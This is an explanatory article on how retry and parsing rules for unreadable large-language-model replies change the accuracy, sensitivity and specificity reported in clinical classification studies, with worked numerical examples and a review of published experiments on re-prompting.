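# Re-prompting after undefined or unparsable outputs: how retry rules affect LLM classification studies on clinical data

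## How a language model's reply becomes a label, and what happens when it does not

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues whatever text it receives, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. Medical researchers use LLMs as classifiers by supplying a clinical note, asking a question with a short list of allowed answers, and recording the answer. The model replies in text, which the researchers' software must convert to a label. This is usually trivial, but it sometimes fails because the reply is empty, evasive, or names a category that isn't on the list. A reply that the software cannot map to exactly one allowed label is called an undefined output. Many researchers respond by asking the model again, sometimes several times, until they get a usable label. A study's policy for doing this is its retry rule, and it affects the reported accuracy, just as the wording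 of the prompt does.

### From note to label

Suppose an emergency department note describes a fifteen-year-old who scratched her forearms with a paperclip after a bad exam and denies wanting to die. The task is to decide whether the note documents self-injurious thoughts or behaviour. Saha and Edgcomb (2026) work through this task on synthetic notes, including one much like this, in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health*, a tutorial for clinical teams. Under their labelling rules the answer is yes, because self-injury counts even when the patient denies suicidal intent.

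The prompt consists of the instructions and the note. The instructions might specify JSON, a plain-text format with named fields that other software can read, in which case the whole reply should be {"label": "Yes"} or {"label": "No"}. A parser, the program or procedure that turns a reply into a label, then looks for the label field. A strict parser accepts only the exact format, while a tolerant one also finds the label inside a sentence such as "The patient denies suicidal ideation, so the answer is No", the kind of reply Saha and Edgcomb got before they required JSON.

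The next step is normalisation, which removes harmless differences, so "YES" and "yes" become the same label. Saha and Edgcomb allow only changes of form. Lower-casing a diagnosis is fine, but shortening "Simple Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia" changes the model's answer. Finally, the software uses the note's identifier to pair the label with the reference standard, which is the label the study treats as correct (usually a human expert's). It also checks that each note has exactly one valid label.

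A reply is valid if it maps to one allowed label, whether or not that label is correct. For example, a tolerant parser maps "So the answer is No" to the label No, so the reply is valid even though No is the wrong label for the paperclip note.

The label a study records can depend on the parser as well as the model's reply. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, takes the first valid answer key in the reply. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks for the requested format and, if that is missing, takes the last label word, so that a provisional answer early in the reasoning does not displace the final one. For the reply "No suicidal intent, but she did injure herself, so Yes," a first-match rule gives No and a last-match rule gives Yes. A parser that accepts only replies with a single label gives neither, which leaves the study with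 an undefined output.

### Why asking twice can give two answers

Models write one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks one token, often by a random draw. That token joins the text and the process repeats (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

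Temperature controls how random the draw is. If a token has score z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the paperclip prompt now requires a bare Yes or No, and the reply can open with one of three tokens: "The", with a score of 2; "Yes", with 1; and "No", with 0. A strict parser will reject a reply that begins with "The". At temperature 1 the three probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "The" rises to 87%. At temperature 0 the decoder takes the token with the highest score, so the reply always opens with "The". Identical resubmission, or sending the same prompt again with the same settings, therefore has about a one in three chance of producing a label at temperature 1 and, in theory, none at temperature 0.

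Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs across runs, though Saha and Edgcomb write that it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has cautioned in its documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. Servers change that order depending on which other requests they process in the same batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks. A retry at temperature 0 will therefore usually reproduce the failure, except occasionally when two tokens were nearly tied.

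Many current models also restrict the temperature setting. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to omit temperature whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Researchers using these models cannot set the temperature to 0 and should expect the model to sample a new reply when they resubmit an identical prompt.

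### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Once every note has a label, the results fit in a four-cell table. The counts below are invented and cover 200 notes, 40 of which document self-injury.

| | Reference standard: present | Reference standard: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Yes | 34 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) |
| Model: No | 6 (false negatives) | 144 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all notes that the model labels correctly, (34 + 144) / 200, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive notes that it labels positive, 34 / 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of truly negative notes that it labels negative, 144 / 160, or 90%. Papers on text extraction usually call sensitivity "recall" and report it with precision, the share of positive labels that are correct (34 / 50, or 68%). The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

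The most important metric depends on the task. Saha and Edgcomb prioritize recall when screening for suicide risk, because a missed case may delay help for a patient in crisis.

An undefined output has no cell in this table. Researchers must put it in one, leave it out, or get another reply.

### Kinds of undefined output

Replies fail for quite different reasons, and the examples below all concern the paperclip note.

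| Kind | Example | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong format | "Yes, she injured herself", where the parser accepts only JSON | The model's grasp of the format; the parser's strictness |
| Label outside the list | "Possible", where the list holds only Yes and No | The model; sometimes a gap in the list |
| Two labels | "Yes for self-injury, No for suicidal intent" | The note, or a question that asks two things |
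| Empty or truncated reply | {"label": and nothing more | Length limits; sometimes the length of the note |
| Abstention | "The note does not say whether the scratches were deliberate" | The note |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss self-harm" | The note's content; the provider's filter |
| Technical failure | A time-out or server error, with no reply at all | Usually the connection or the server |

Format errors reveal little about the patient, but they matter when evaluating the model, because a hospital that wants to run it unattended needs replies that software can read. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format, can prevent many of these errors. Labels outside the list are harder to judge. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, asked an older model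 to sort a fixed list of symptoms, and it returned "difficulty taking a deep breath" where the list had "shortness of breath". Someone has to make a clinical decision about whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

Abstentions and double labels carry the most information about the patient, or at least about what the clinician wrote down. Whether an abstention counts as undefined depends on the study design. In *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability*, one prompt let the model answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to questions such as whether a patient walks unaided, while a second allowed only "yes" or "no", so "unknown" was valid under the first prompt but undefined under the second. A prompt can also specify in advance how to label doubtful cases. The one in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* allowed only "diseased"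 and "no disease", and required the model to label every uncertain finding "diseased".

Refusals depend on what the note is about, so they are not random. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) attribute the refusals in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* to content filters that ordinary hospital notes triggered by mistake. Refusals are also easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a declined request returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", and that model has safety filters for both biology and cybersecurity. A script that checks only for failed requests will miss such a refusal. Other providers have similar codes. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, a reference page for Amazon's model-hosting service, lists separate values for filtered content, an intervening guardrail and malformed output.

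Technical failures are the kind least related to what a note says. An overloaded server, for example, has nothing to do with the patient. But time-outs may be more common for long notes, and a note that exceeds the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once) will fail on every attempt. Long notes may well belong to patients with complicated histories, so a study that loses these notes could lose those patients disproportionately.

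Published classifications divide these failures differently. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, separates wrong answers from "extraction failures", where text arrived but no answer could be found in it, and from "hard failures" such as crashes and time-outs. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) groups empty replies, refusals and answers outside the valid set as "unextractable". Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, sorted faulty outputs into missing, inconsistent and hallucinated. They use "inconsistent" for different outputs given to similar inputs, though each output may be valid on its own.

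### What researchers can do with an undefined output

Five of the possible responses need no new query to any model:

- Count it as wrong. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), on bar exam questions, does this after applying a deliberately relaxed parser. Unreadable replies then lower the accuracy.
- Drop the case, as Mukherjee and colleagues did in their main analysis. The accuracy then describes only the cases that the model answered.
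- Assign a fallback value, a fixed label or score for every case without a valid output. If the value is "No", each unreadable positive case becomes a missed one. Saha and Edgcomb advise against default values in clinical use, because a clinician may act on one without knowing that the extraction failed.
- Guess at random, which *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, does when the model gives no answer. Some guesses will be right by luck.
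- Re-read the stored reply with a more tolerant parser. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark on cultural norms, takes this step before any new query, and it recovers answers that the model had already given.

The other four bring in a model or a person:

- Resubmit the identical prompt and take whatever the new draw brings.
- Send a corrective re-prompt, which adds something to the original request, such as the parser's error message or a sterner instruction ("Reply with Yes or No and nothing else"). The second answer is then an answer to a different prompt.
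- Have a second model extract the label from the first one's reply. Mukherjee and colleagues used this method for all their replies. Its weak point is a vague reply, where the second model may supply a verdict that the first never gave.
- Pass the case to a human, which is what Saha and Edgcomb recommend for anything that the software cannot reliably parse. If the human reads the note instead of the reply, the resulting label measures the human.

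Studies often combine several of these methods. *ScopeBench* re-reads the reply, then queries the model again, and marks any case still unresolved as "UNKNOWN". These cases stay in the denominator of every rate but don't count as errors of any type.

The response to a failed reply should depend on the kind of failure. Anthropic's developer page *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends a higher length limit or a request to continue when a reply breaks off. When a reply is empty, it recommends a new message such as "Please continue", because sending the empty reply back unchanged will not help. For most refusals, it suggests trying another Claude model. Switching models is sensible in a working product, but in a study measuring one model's accuracy, it would mix a second model's answers into the first one's score.

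### The parts of a retry rule

A complete retry rule has four parts. The trigger is the event that causes a new query, and it should refer to a stated parser, because a strict parser will cause retries that a tolerant one would not. The message is what is sent on a retry, which may repeat or change the original prompt and settings and may include the failed reply. The cap is the maximum number of attempts per case, including the first. The last resort is what happens if the cap is reached without a usable label. It must not require another query to the model under test, so the case might be counted as wrong or handed to a human.

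For the paperclip note, a full rule might be to resend the prompt at the same settings, with the added line "Return only the JSON object", whenever the strict parser does not find exactly one label. The rule would allow at most three attempts, and if all three failed, the note would be counted as an error and flagged for review. *Factors and determinants of primary care to tertiary care referrals in Singapore* states its rule in one sentence, which says that the team ran the analysis again for unclear results. "Unclear" could cover anything from a broken format to a label that looked odd to the person checking it. A rule that applies only to unreadable replies leaves readable mistakes alone, while one that applies to odd-looking labels gives the model a second chance at answers it had already got wrong.

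## What a retry rule does to the accuracy being measured

A retry rule determines which replies count towards accuracy, so the same model can have different accuracies on the same notes under different rules. The differences can be calculated from two probabilities for each case x: v(x), the chance that a single reply is valid, and a(x), the chance that it is both valid and correct. The paperclip note might have v = 0.6 and a = 0.45. Out of 100 replies, on average, 40 would then be undefined and 45 would have the right label. The model's accuracy on that note among valid replies is a/v, or 75%.

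### One query per case

Suppose the researchers prompt the model only once per case. First-attempt accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of all cases, so every undefined output counts as an error. Its expected value is the mean of a. Answered-only accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of cases with a valid output, which gives the mean of a divided by the mean of v.

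Some studies report accuracy both as a share of all cases and as a share of valid outputs. *CausalEvo* (Zhang, 2026), a study of medical calculations, calls the first overall accuracy and the second accuracy on valid outputs. Zhang's method got 72 of 120 cases right with one invalid output, so the two figures were 60.0% and 60.5%. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (Bradley, 2025) defined accuracy as the share of valid answers that were correct, but also plotted the stricter version, which counts all cases. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports "strict" accuracy, also calculated over all cases, alongside the validity rate.

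First-attempt accuracy is answered-only accuracy multiplied by the share of valid outputs, so it can be much lower when many outputs are invalid. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to return a probability for every option of a survey question, and 57% of its outputs on US social attitudes were invalid. Its accuracy was 0.51 on valid outputs and 0.22 (0.51 × 0.43) on all outputs. On questions about values from 63 countries, 85% of its outputs were invalid, and its accuracy was 0.18 on valid outputs and 0.03 on all outputs. The two figures were the same for the models with almost no invalid outputs.

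Counting unreadable replies as errors and dropping them both give valid accuracy figures, but the figures measure different things. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, the model Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies on 2,771 of 38,377 documents, and dropping them raised its accuracy by about three points. The paper notes that counting them as errors mixes the ability to classify with the ability to follow instructions. An unattended system needs both abilities, but a team asking only whether the model understands the documents would rather separate them.

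How a study handles missing results can also change comparisons between test conditions. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, reports as its main result a 72.9% reduction in a failure measure between two conditions. That figure excludes cases with missing results, which were not a random subset. Counting the missing results as incorrect lowered the reduction to 55.5%. Reweighting the remaining cases to resemble the full set gave 72.9% again, but reweighting can correct only for features the researchers measured.

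### Adding retries

Now suppose the researchers resubmit the identical prompt until a valid reply arrives, with at most K attempts in all. The chance that the first valid reply arrives on attempt k and is correct is (1 − v)^(k − 1) × a, meaning k − 1 failures and then a success. Adding up these chances from the first attempt to the last gives

(a/v) × (1 − (1 − v)^K)

The first factor is the accuracy given that at least one of the K replies is valid, and the second is the chance that at least one is. If a case that reaches the cap without a label counts as an error, after-retry accuracy is the mean of this product over all cases. With no cap, the second factor becomes 1, so after-retry accuracy is the mean of a/v. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, uses K = 2. After a format failure, the same prompt is run once more, and if that also fails, the result is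 treated as missing.

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* the same formula for any "verifier" that accepts some replies and rejects others. A parser is a verifier that checks only form. The proof also covers always drawing K replies and picking one of the valid ones at random, which has the same expected accuracy as stopping at the first valid reply. A majority vote among the valid replies can give a different result.

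The formula needs three assumptions. Attempts on the same case must be independent, so that a failure doesn't change the odds for the next attempt. The prompt, temperature, model version and other settings must stay fixed. And v must be above zero, because a case that never gets a valid reply stays undefined after any number of retries.

Ordinary software can break the first two without anyone noticing. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a system that stores each model answer and returns it when the same request is repeated, unless the user asks for a refresh. This makes runs repeatable, but an identical retry would return the stored failure. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new model version behind an unchanged name, so a team that retries its failures a week later may be mixing answers from two models.

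### A thousand patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 have clear notes and 200 have ambiguous ones. The model always gives a valid reply to a clear note, and 95% of those replies are correct. For ambiguous notes, only 40% of replies are valid, and 55% of the valid ones are correct, so the probability a that a reply is both valid and correct is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22.

One query per patient produces, on average, 760 correct labels for the clear notes and 44 for the ambiguous ones. It also produces 76 wrong labels and 120 undefined outputs. What happens to those 120 determines the accuracy:

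| Rule | Correct labels | Divided by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, failures count as errors | 804 | 1,000 | 80.4% |
| One query, failures dropped | 804 | 880 | 91.4% |
| Up to three attempts, then an error | 846 | 1,000 | 84.6% |
| Retries without a cap | 870 | 1,000 | 87.0% |
| One query, then a coin flip between two labels | 864 | 1,000 | 86.4% |

The 80.4% is the chance that one query gives a correct, readable label for a patient from this group. That is the relevant figure for a hospital that plans to query the model once per patient and act on whatever it returns.

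A clinician can use the 91.4% to judge how far to trust a label the model has returned. The figure excludes the 120 patients without a label, and nearly all of its advantage comes from that exclusion, because all 120 have ambiguous notes.

With three attempts in all, an ambiguous note gets a label with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. About 43 patients still have no label and count as errors. The resulting accuracy of 84.6% therefore depends on the cap, and a cap of two attempts would give 83.0%. As the cap rises, accuracy approaches 87.0%, which is the model's accuracy when every patient eventually gets a label.

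The coin flip comes within a point of the uncapped retries, though it adds no information about any patient. It gets 60 of the 120 right by chance, while the uncapped retries get 66 right because the model's accuracy on ambiguous notes is only 55%. A reader who sees only 86.4% can't tell whether those 120 answers came from a coin flip or from the model. Chance-level fallbacks also appear in published work. On multiple-choice questions, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) scores an invalid output as 0.25 instead of zero, and it also reports the results with invalid outputs marked wrong.

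### Why dropping and retrying disagree

Dropping failures and retrying them give different accuracies because dropping gives each patient a weight of v, while retrying without a cap gives every patient a weight of one. With dropping, a clear note counts fully in the 91.4% and an ambiguous one counts as 0.4 of a patient, so the 200 ambiguous patients count as 80.

Let v be the probability that one attempt at a case yields a valid label, and a the probability that it yields a correct one, so that a/v is the accuracy of valid labels. Answered-only accuracy minus uncapped after-retry accuracy equals the covariance between v and a/v across cases, divided by the mean of v. If notes that more often get a valid label also have more accurate valid labels, the covariance is positive and dropping failures gives a higher accuracy than retrying them. If v and a/v are uncorrelated, the two figures agree.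 Answered-only accuracy could also be the lower figure, for instance if a model wrote long, unparsable explanations mostly on notes where its valid labels were usually correct.

The positive case is probably the usual one, though the best evidence among these sources comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write code repeatedly until it passed a set of tests. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and code that passed their tests was more likely to still be wrong.

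Two teams with identical replies could reach opposite conclusions about whether retries help or hurt accuracy if one divides by the number of patients with a label and the other by the number of all patients. In the thousand patients, accuracy among those with a label falls from 91.4% after one attempt to 88.4% after three, while accuracy over all patients rises from 80.4% to 84.6%. Both approach 87.0% with more attempts.

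Retries also create wrong labels. Without a cap, they turn the 120 undefined outputs into 66 correct labels and 54 incorrect ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what would otherwise have happened to those patients. If a clinician would have read their notes, 54 of them get a wrong label instead of a careful reading. Stroebl and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as a chosen penalty. Under that scoring, retrying an ambiguous note is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. A missed case in a suicide-risk screen surely warrants a larger penalty than that. On the coding problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten even when computing was treated as free, and it could be zero if the penalty was high enough.

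### When failures depend on the diagnosis

In the first example, whether a note was ambiguous did not depend on whether the patient had the condition. Suppose instead that failures are more common among patients who have it. There are 200 diseased and 800 healthy patients, and the model's output is undefined for 30% of the diseased and 2% of the healthy. When the model gives a label, it is correct 90% of the time in both groups.

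Of the 200 diseased patients, 60 have no label, 126 have a correct one and 14 an incorrect one. Sensitivity is 126/140, or 90%, if the researchers drop the failures. If the failures count as misses, it is 126/200, or 63%. The choice has far less effect on specificity, because only 16 of the 800 healthy patients have an undefined output:

| Treatment of undefined outputs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
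|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Counted as errors in both groups | 63.0% | 88.2% |
| Fallback value "No" | 63.0% | 90.2% |
| Fallback value "Yes" | 93.0% | 88.2% |

Researchers who study diagnostic tests faced this problem long before language models, with scans too blurred to read. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends an "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. The second row of the table uses this approach. However, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite work in which it produced substantially biased estimates, as did counting all such results as positive or all as negative. So 63% is a reasonable estimate of the share of diseased patients one query will find, but it understates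 how well the model recognises the disease when it gives a label.

Even a low overall failure rate can substantially change the measured results. Only 76 of the 1,000 outputs are undefined, but counting them as errors lowers accuracy from 90.0% to 83.2% and sensitivity by 27 points. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that 94.2% of 52,500 judgments were readable, and that for five of seven models the treatment of the rest changed the total error rate by less than 0.02. That result is solid for total error, but sensitivity needs a separate check when a condition affects a small share of patients.

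The effect of retrying on the 60 diseased patients without a label depends on whether the same notes fail each time. If every diseased patient's note has a 30% chance of failing on each attempt, three attempts would raise sensitivity from 63% to 87.6%, and further attempts would bring it close to 90%. If 60 particular notes always fail and the other 140 never do, sensitivity stays at 63% after any number of retries. A single run can't distinguish these cases, but a second attempt on the 60 failed notes can, because about 18 would fail again in the first case and all 60 would in the second.

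Most real data probably lie between these two cases. In Iyengar's mathematics example, Llama 3 8B solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A retry calculation based on the average failure rate is too optimistic for the same reason.

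When failure and disease go together, a retry rule that keeps only the final label also discards information. In this example, 60 of the 76 undefined outputs (79%) come from diseased patients, who make up 20% of the whole group. Stahlmann and colleagues point out that one can usually repeat a diagnostic test when the reason for an unreadable result is clearly unrelated to the condition, but when it is related, the failure is itself informative. The fallback "Yes" uses that information, which is how it reaches a sensitivity of 93%. However, researchers would have to choose such a fallback before looking at the reference labels to avoid fitting the rule to them.

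### Retrying as rejection sampling

The formulas give the accuracy after retries but not which labels the retries favour. Resubmitting an identical prompt until the reply is valid is a form of rejection sampling, in which draws from a distribution are discarded until one meets a condition. The chance of ending with a particular valid reply w is P(w)/v, where P(w) is its chance on a single query. The retry loop therefore samples from the model's own distribution, conditional on the reply being valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives the same distribution for models that must produce text in a formal grammar.

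Valid replies keep their relative odds under this procedure, so a reply that was twice as likely as another on a single query is still twice as likely after the retries. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes conditioning as the only method with this property, and blocking invalid tokens during generation only approximates it.

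Retrying until an output is valid takes an unpredictable number of queries, 1/v on average. For an ambiguous note from the first example, the average is 2.5. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report a much worse case, in which a model wrote test files for a database program and only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied the grammar. At that rate, a valid output takes about 250 attempts on average, and a cap of three would leave nearly 99% of cases without one.

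Retrying keeps the odds among valid replies the same, but the parser determines which replies are valid. Suppose the model has three possible replies to the paperclip note: a bare "Yes" with probability 0.3, a bare "No" with probability 0.2, and a sentence that concludes no, such as "She denies wanting to die, so the answer is No," with probability 0.5. A strict parser rejects the sentence, while a tolerant one reads it as "No."

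| Procedure | Yes | No | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parser, one query | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Strict parser, retries without a cap | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Tolerant parser, one query | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The model answers no in seven replies out of ten, but the strict parser with retries records Yes six times out of ten. No single step looks like tampering, because each retry repeats the same prompt at the same settings and the parser applies the same rule to both labels. The shift happens because the model tends to use the rejected format when its answer is no.

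The correct label for this note is Yes, so the strict parser with retries is right 60% of the time and the tolerant one 30%. The strict parser would look better in a comparison of accuracy, but only because it discards wrong answers that come with an explanation. On a note where the correct label is No, the strict parser would score 40% and the tolerant one 70%. If explanations mostly accompanied negative answers across a whole study, strict parsing with retries would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and the accuracy figure alone might not show either change.

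### Temperature zero and corrective re-prompts

In theory, a model at temperature 0 repeats its reply exactly. If it does, v is either 0 or 1 for each note. Every note that needs a retry then has v = 0, so the accuracy after retries equals the first-attempt accuracy for any K.

Rounding differences occasionally change the output by breaking a near-tie between tokens, but this is a poor substitute for drawing a new sample from the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across graphics processors and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly.

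A corrective re-prompt can succeed even at temperature 0, but the formulas no longer apply because the prompt has changed. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models for JSON that met a detailed specification and sent back the validator's error message after each failure. None of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts was valid, but 240 of its second attempts were. Estimating v from the first attempts would have given zero and predicted that every retry would fail.

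With one corrective re-prompt, the expected accuracy is the mean of a₁ + (1 − v₁) × a₂, where a₁ and v₁ belong to the original prompt and a₂ is the chance that the reply to the new message is valid and correct, given that the first attempt failed. Nothing about the first attempt determines a₂. In the thousand patients, suppose that "Reply with Yes or No and nothing else" gets a label for all 120 remaining notes. Accuracy is 88.8% if 70% of those labels are correct, which is better than identical retries could ever achieve, and 85.2% if 40% are correct. If the sterner wording only makes the model guess, half are correct and accuracy is 86.4%, as with the coin. A study has to measure the accuracy of those 120 labels separately, because readers can't tell from the total which of these happened.

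### Checks that know the right answer

Suppose a study checks that each reply contains one allowed label, but also compares that label with the reference standard and re-prompts whenever they disagree. A case then ends up correct unless all K attempts fail to produce the right label, so its expected accuracy is 1 − (1 − a)^K, where a is the chance that a single attempt gives the right label. For the thousand patients, three attempts would give 90.5% accuracy instead of the 84.6% under the label-only check, and ten would give 98.3% instead of 86.9%. The model would be no better than before. Under the same rule, random guessing between two equally likely labels would be right 87.5% of the time within three attempts.

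Iyengar's mathematics figures show the same effect with a real model. A user whose check identified every correct solution would get the rise from 27% to 61% in ten attempts. Such a check exists in some fields. For example, software can verify a formal proof without a reference proof, but no comparable program can confirm a diagnosis from a clinical note.

Researchers can accidentally introduce a mild form of retrying until the answer is right. This can happen when a reviewer sees the reference labels while deciding which replies are "unclear". In the first example, the model mislabels 40 of the 800 clear notes. If the reviewer finds those 40 replies odd and retries them once, 38 return with the correct label, and accuracy over all 1,000 patients rises by 3.8 percentage points. If the reviewer had instead retried 40 clear notes at random, the number of correct labels among them would have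 stayed at about 38.

Automatic checks can leak in the same way. A check might reject the label "No" whenever the patient's record contains a billing code for self-harm. If the researchers also used that code to set the reference standard, the check leaks part of the correct answer into the model's score. Stroebl and colleagues avoided a similar mistake in their coding experiments by filtering programs with one set of tests and grading them with a more extensive set. Many programs passed the first set but failed the second, and using one set for both would have hidden those errors.

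Diagnostic researchers use blinding to guard against a related bias. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that when an expert panel sets the reference standard, its members must not know the result of the test under study, or the test may look more accurate than it is. Conversely, a person who sorts replies into usable and unusable should not see the reference labels.

A retry rule can check the content of an answer without using the correct diagnosis. For example, it could reject any "Yes" that lacks a supporting quotation from the note. A useful test is whether a hospital could run the same check on a new patient whose diagnosis is not yet known. If it could, the measured accuracy is that of the model and the check together, and a paper should report it that way.

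## Experiments on asking again: how often retries succeed and whether the answers are right

Whether a retry rule helps depends on how often a new attempt gives a valid output and how often that output is correct. Researchers have measured both, though rarely together, on programming tasks, data extraction and quiz questions.

### Repairing the format

Verma's study of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models covers 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed. In each run, the model picked out the people, places and things named in a question, listed facts about them, and then answered the question. The prompt for each of these three steps specified a JSON structure with required fields, allowed values, length limits and a pattern for identifiers. Pydantic, a Python data-validation library, checked each reply against this structure. If a reply failed the check, the model received it back with the error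 message and could try up to three more times.

| What was wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON wrapped in a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| A field broke a length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| An identifier broke the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The model returned the specification instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| A value outside the allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
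| Other unreadable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

A code fence is a line of three backticks above and below a block of code, which chat programs use for display. Verma's prompt prohibited fences, but 681 replies had them. Only 327 of these (48.0%) passed once the fence was removed. Of the other 354, 327 also exceeded a length limit, 26 had a bad identifier and one lacked a field. Because the parser stopped at the backticks, the retry messages for these 354 replies reported unreadable JSON but not the further fault. They made up almost a third of all 1,101 retry messages.

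Corrective re-prompts nevertheless worked very well. Of 2,896 first attempts, 2,192 were valid, and 679 of the 704 failures (96%) led to a valid output within the cap. Leaving out Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed every first attempt, the figure is 228 of 229. Verma's totals also give Haiku's success rate at each attempt:

| Attempt | Haiku 4.5 replies | Valid | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 | 0% |
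| 2 | 475 | 240 | 51% |
| 3 | 235 | 91 | 39% |
| 4 | 144 | 120 | 83% |

The success rate was highest on the last attempt, which is odd because the hard cases should be the ones left over. The hidden faults probably explain this. On the second attempt, 165 replies still had a fence, so the next error message again mentioned only unreadable JSON. By the third attempt the fences were gone, and every remaining failure was a length violation, which the error message now identified.

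A parser that removed fences would have turned 294 of the 704 failed first attempts into valid outputs, making those retries unnecessary.

Verma checked only the form of the replies, so a reply that named the wrong person in perfect JSON counted as a success. The failures also differ from those of a typical labelling task. Eight were values outside the allowed list, the closest equivalent to an invalid label. The 96% is good evidence that current models can fix their formatting when given the error message, but not that a model that failed to choose between Yes and No will choose correctly when asked again. Because every retry included the error message, the study can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again.

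### When the same prompt fails again

*ScopeBench* asked 21 models multiple-choice and yes/no questions about cultural norms. Its team first re-read the unparsable replies with a more tolerant parser, which left 74 unreadable replies from Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team then resubmitted the prompt for each of these once, without adding any message, and got no readable replies.

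None of the 74 resubmissions worked. If each had even a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 98%. These three models gave readable replies to more than 99% of the questions overall, so if failures were random, nearly all 74 retries should have worked. Evidently the same questions fail repeatedly, as in the hypothetical case of 60 notes that never get a label. A low temperature would produce the same pattern, though, so the result doesn't prove that these questions would keep failing however many fresh draws were taken.

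Re-parsing the existing replies recovered far more labels than asking again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 1,075 unreadable replies on the classification and attribution questions, and the tolerant parser extracted a label from 466 of them at no cost. Many of the others were refusals, with the explanation that Haiku was designed for software development and couldn't assess social norms. The team did not resubmit those because it expected the same prompt to produce the same refusal.

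The difference between Verma's 96% and *ScopeBench*'s 0% doesn't show that the error message helped, because Verma's failures included hundreds that a tolerant parser could have read, while *ScopeBench* had already removed such cases before retrying. A fair test has to run the same task with and without the message.

### Does the error message help?

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python programs to answer 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, with three runs per question in each condition. In one condition, the model received a short description of what had gone wrong after a failed attempt. In another, it received the original request again, with no sign that anything had failed. Both conditions allowed three attempts in total.

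A retry followed automatically if the program broke a safety rule, crashed or printed its result in the wrong form. Necula scored correctness separately, and counted an answer as exactly correct only if the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all right.

| | Error message sent | Same request resent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 |
| Runs that needed a retry | 20 | 15 |
| Retried runs that gave usable output | 20 | 13 |
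| Retried runs that became exactly correct | 14 | 10 |
| Exactly correct, all runs | 69 | 69 |

The message made no detectable difference. Retried runs became correct 70% of the time with it and 67% without it, and the totals were identical. The 95% interval for the difference in overall accuracy runs from about −12 to +13 percentage points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

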